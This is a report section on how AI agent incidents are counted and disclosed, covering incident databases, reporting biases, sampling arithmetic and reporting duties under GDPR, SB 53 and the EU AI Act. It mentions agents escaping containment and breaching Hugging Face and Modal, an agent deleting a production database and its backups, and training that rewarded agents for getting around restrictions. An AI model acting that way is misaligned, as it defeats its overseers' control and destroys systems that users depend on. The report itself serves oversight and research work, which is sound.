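### What incident collections count

A handful of cases is a weak basis for a ranking, so a forecaster might turn to incident databases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started from two public collections, the AI Incident Database, with 1,505 records, and AIAAIC, with 2,249. Removing duplicates and checking the original reports left 695 incidents that involved real agents. One of the paper's methods was to look for incidents linked to 98 agent products, which makes a failure by a well-known coding agent easier to find than one by an agent that an insurer built for itself.

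*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events. An agent built on generative AI acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. The researchers warn that this percentage does not measure the risk of using agents, because the collection includes many demonstrations and security reports in which nobody suffered harm.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* used eight AI agents to search for incidents, each covering one area of agent use. This should help to find cases outside software, but the number of incidents in each area partly depends on how thoroughly its agent searched. The study also records the setting where the agent in each incident worked, which is fairly close to a business function. Labellers disagreed about 134 incidents, more than half of the total. They agreed least (a kappa of 0.65) on whether an agent's decision had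 caused the harm, a point Amazon also disputes about its outage.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure, someone has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's scope. The biases at each filter multiply. If one kind of incident has an 80% chance of passing each of the four filters, 41% of such incidents enter the database. If another kind has a 40% chance at each, under 3% do, which makes it 16 times less likely to appear.

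According to the framework, an incident database is most likely to include harm that is sudden, dramatic, new and clearly caused by AI, with vocal English-speaking victims. An agent that wipes a database fits much of that description, but one that screens out older job applicants may not appear until somebody sues.

Misbehaviour may also look more concentrated at AI developers than it is because of journalists' interest in them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that the incident databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large AI companies in English-speaking countries. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the paper's sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

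Changes in the number of reported incidents over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention to AI raises the number of reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that under-reporting is probably the much larger effect.

Individual entries can also be wrong. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which reproduces a news article about PocketOS, dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with summaries written by AI. Its *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) reports breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal, yet concludes that no direct harm had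 occurred. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classifies the deletion as direct harm. A forecaster who counted only incidents classified as direct harm would include the deletion and leave out the much larger breaches.

Companies' annual reports are little help. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) searched such reports for AI incidents that had actually happened and found five passages in four reports.

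### Is software first, or only the best watched?

In these cases, agents misbehaved in everyday software operations before they did in AI developers' research, though the most serious case came from research. Amazon's outage came seven months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Misbehaviour by agents may surface first in software teams and AI laboratories because they keep unusually good records. METR could analyse about 1,300 transcripts of what OpenAI's agents did and how they reasoned. After its own incident, AISI scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A personnel department that keeps only the final shortlist would have no transcripts to check.

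The invented numbers for software and hiring show how serious this objection is. If each case in hiring has a 0.5% chance of becoming known, there could be almost 600 cases before the chance of hearing about none fell to 5%. In software, where each case has a 24% chance, it would take only 11. A lack of known cases in hiring is therefore almost no evidence that agents behave well there.

The lack of well-known cases is somewhat better evidence that misbehaviour is rare in payments than in other areas, because unpaid suppliers complain. British financial firms rarely let agents make payments, which probably explains the lack of cases better than poor detection does. A bank could still correct an agent's mistake and compensate the customer without telling anyone else.

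However, even the AI developers, who were watched most closely, were not watched well. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs but missed their significance, and strangers found the wiki posts. AI research may therefore also have many unknown cases, and the gap in detection between it and other functions may be smaller than the objection assumes.

Real misbehaviour may also be more frequent at AI developers, because they run their most capable models before anyone else can and often switch off safeguards to find out what the models can do. OpenAI's investigation found that the company's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which could have made the behaviour more common.

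The main argument for expecting misbehaviour to surface first in software generally is the number of actions agents take there. Software accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and finance for a few per cent at most. If people approved the same share of actions in both, finance would need roughly ten times as much misbehaviour per call to have as many real cases. That is possible, because a finance agent may need far fewer calls to reach a decision that matters.

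There is good evidence that the first public reports of misbehaviour by agents come from software and AI research, and fairly good evidence that the first serious, easily visible harm, such as outages and break-ins, occurs there too. The evidence can't show where agents first misbehaved.

An audit could provide better evidence if it drew agent runs at random from software, finance, customer service and hiring, and reviewed them all with the same care. The comparison would then no longer depend on which department notices or publishes its mistakes. If agents misbehave in one run in 1,000, auditors would need about 3,000 runs from a function for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Comparing the rates of two functions would take many more.

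### Legal and voluntary duties to report

Most of these cases became public only through a victim, a founder, a leak or outside researchers. Reporting duties could make disclosure more regular, but they cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required a firm to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning that it has lost or exposed personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This can apply to a deleted customer database, whether an agent or an employee deleted it. But the notification goes to the authority, so the public may never hear of the breach.

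California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days of discovering them. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Nobody reported injuries at Hugging Face, so it is debatable whether the break-in qualifies. The law does not apply to firms that only use AI, such as PocketOS. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance.

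Article 73 of the EU's AI Act would cover more of ordinary business. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights can count as serious incidents, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring agent could qualify. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for hiring and credit systems. Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply, so a lack of reports under it is not yet evidence that agents are behaving well.

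OpenAI has also voluntarily committed to investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions. After the discovery of the wiki posts, it acknowledged that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out the process and comes with six reports from the previous six months. OpenAI decides which cases to include, so the number it publishes will depend on its own criteria as well as on how its models behave.

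A reporting duty also can't reveal cases that nobody has detected. In the invented example, employers detect ten of the 200 cases in hiring and disclose one. If a law raised the chance of disclosing a detected case from 10% to 90% and the authorities published every report, the public would know of nine. The other 191 would stay hidden, 190 of them because nobody had detected them.
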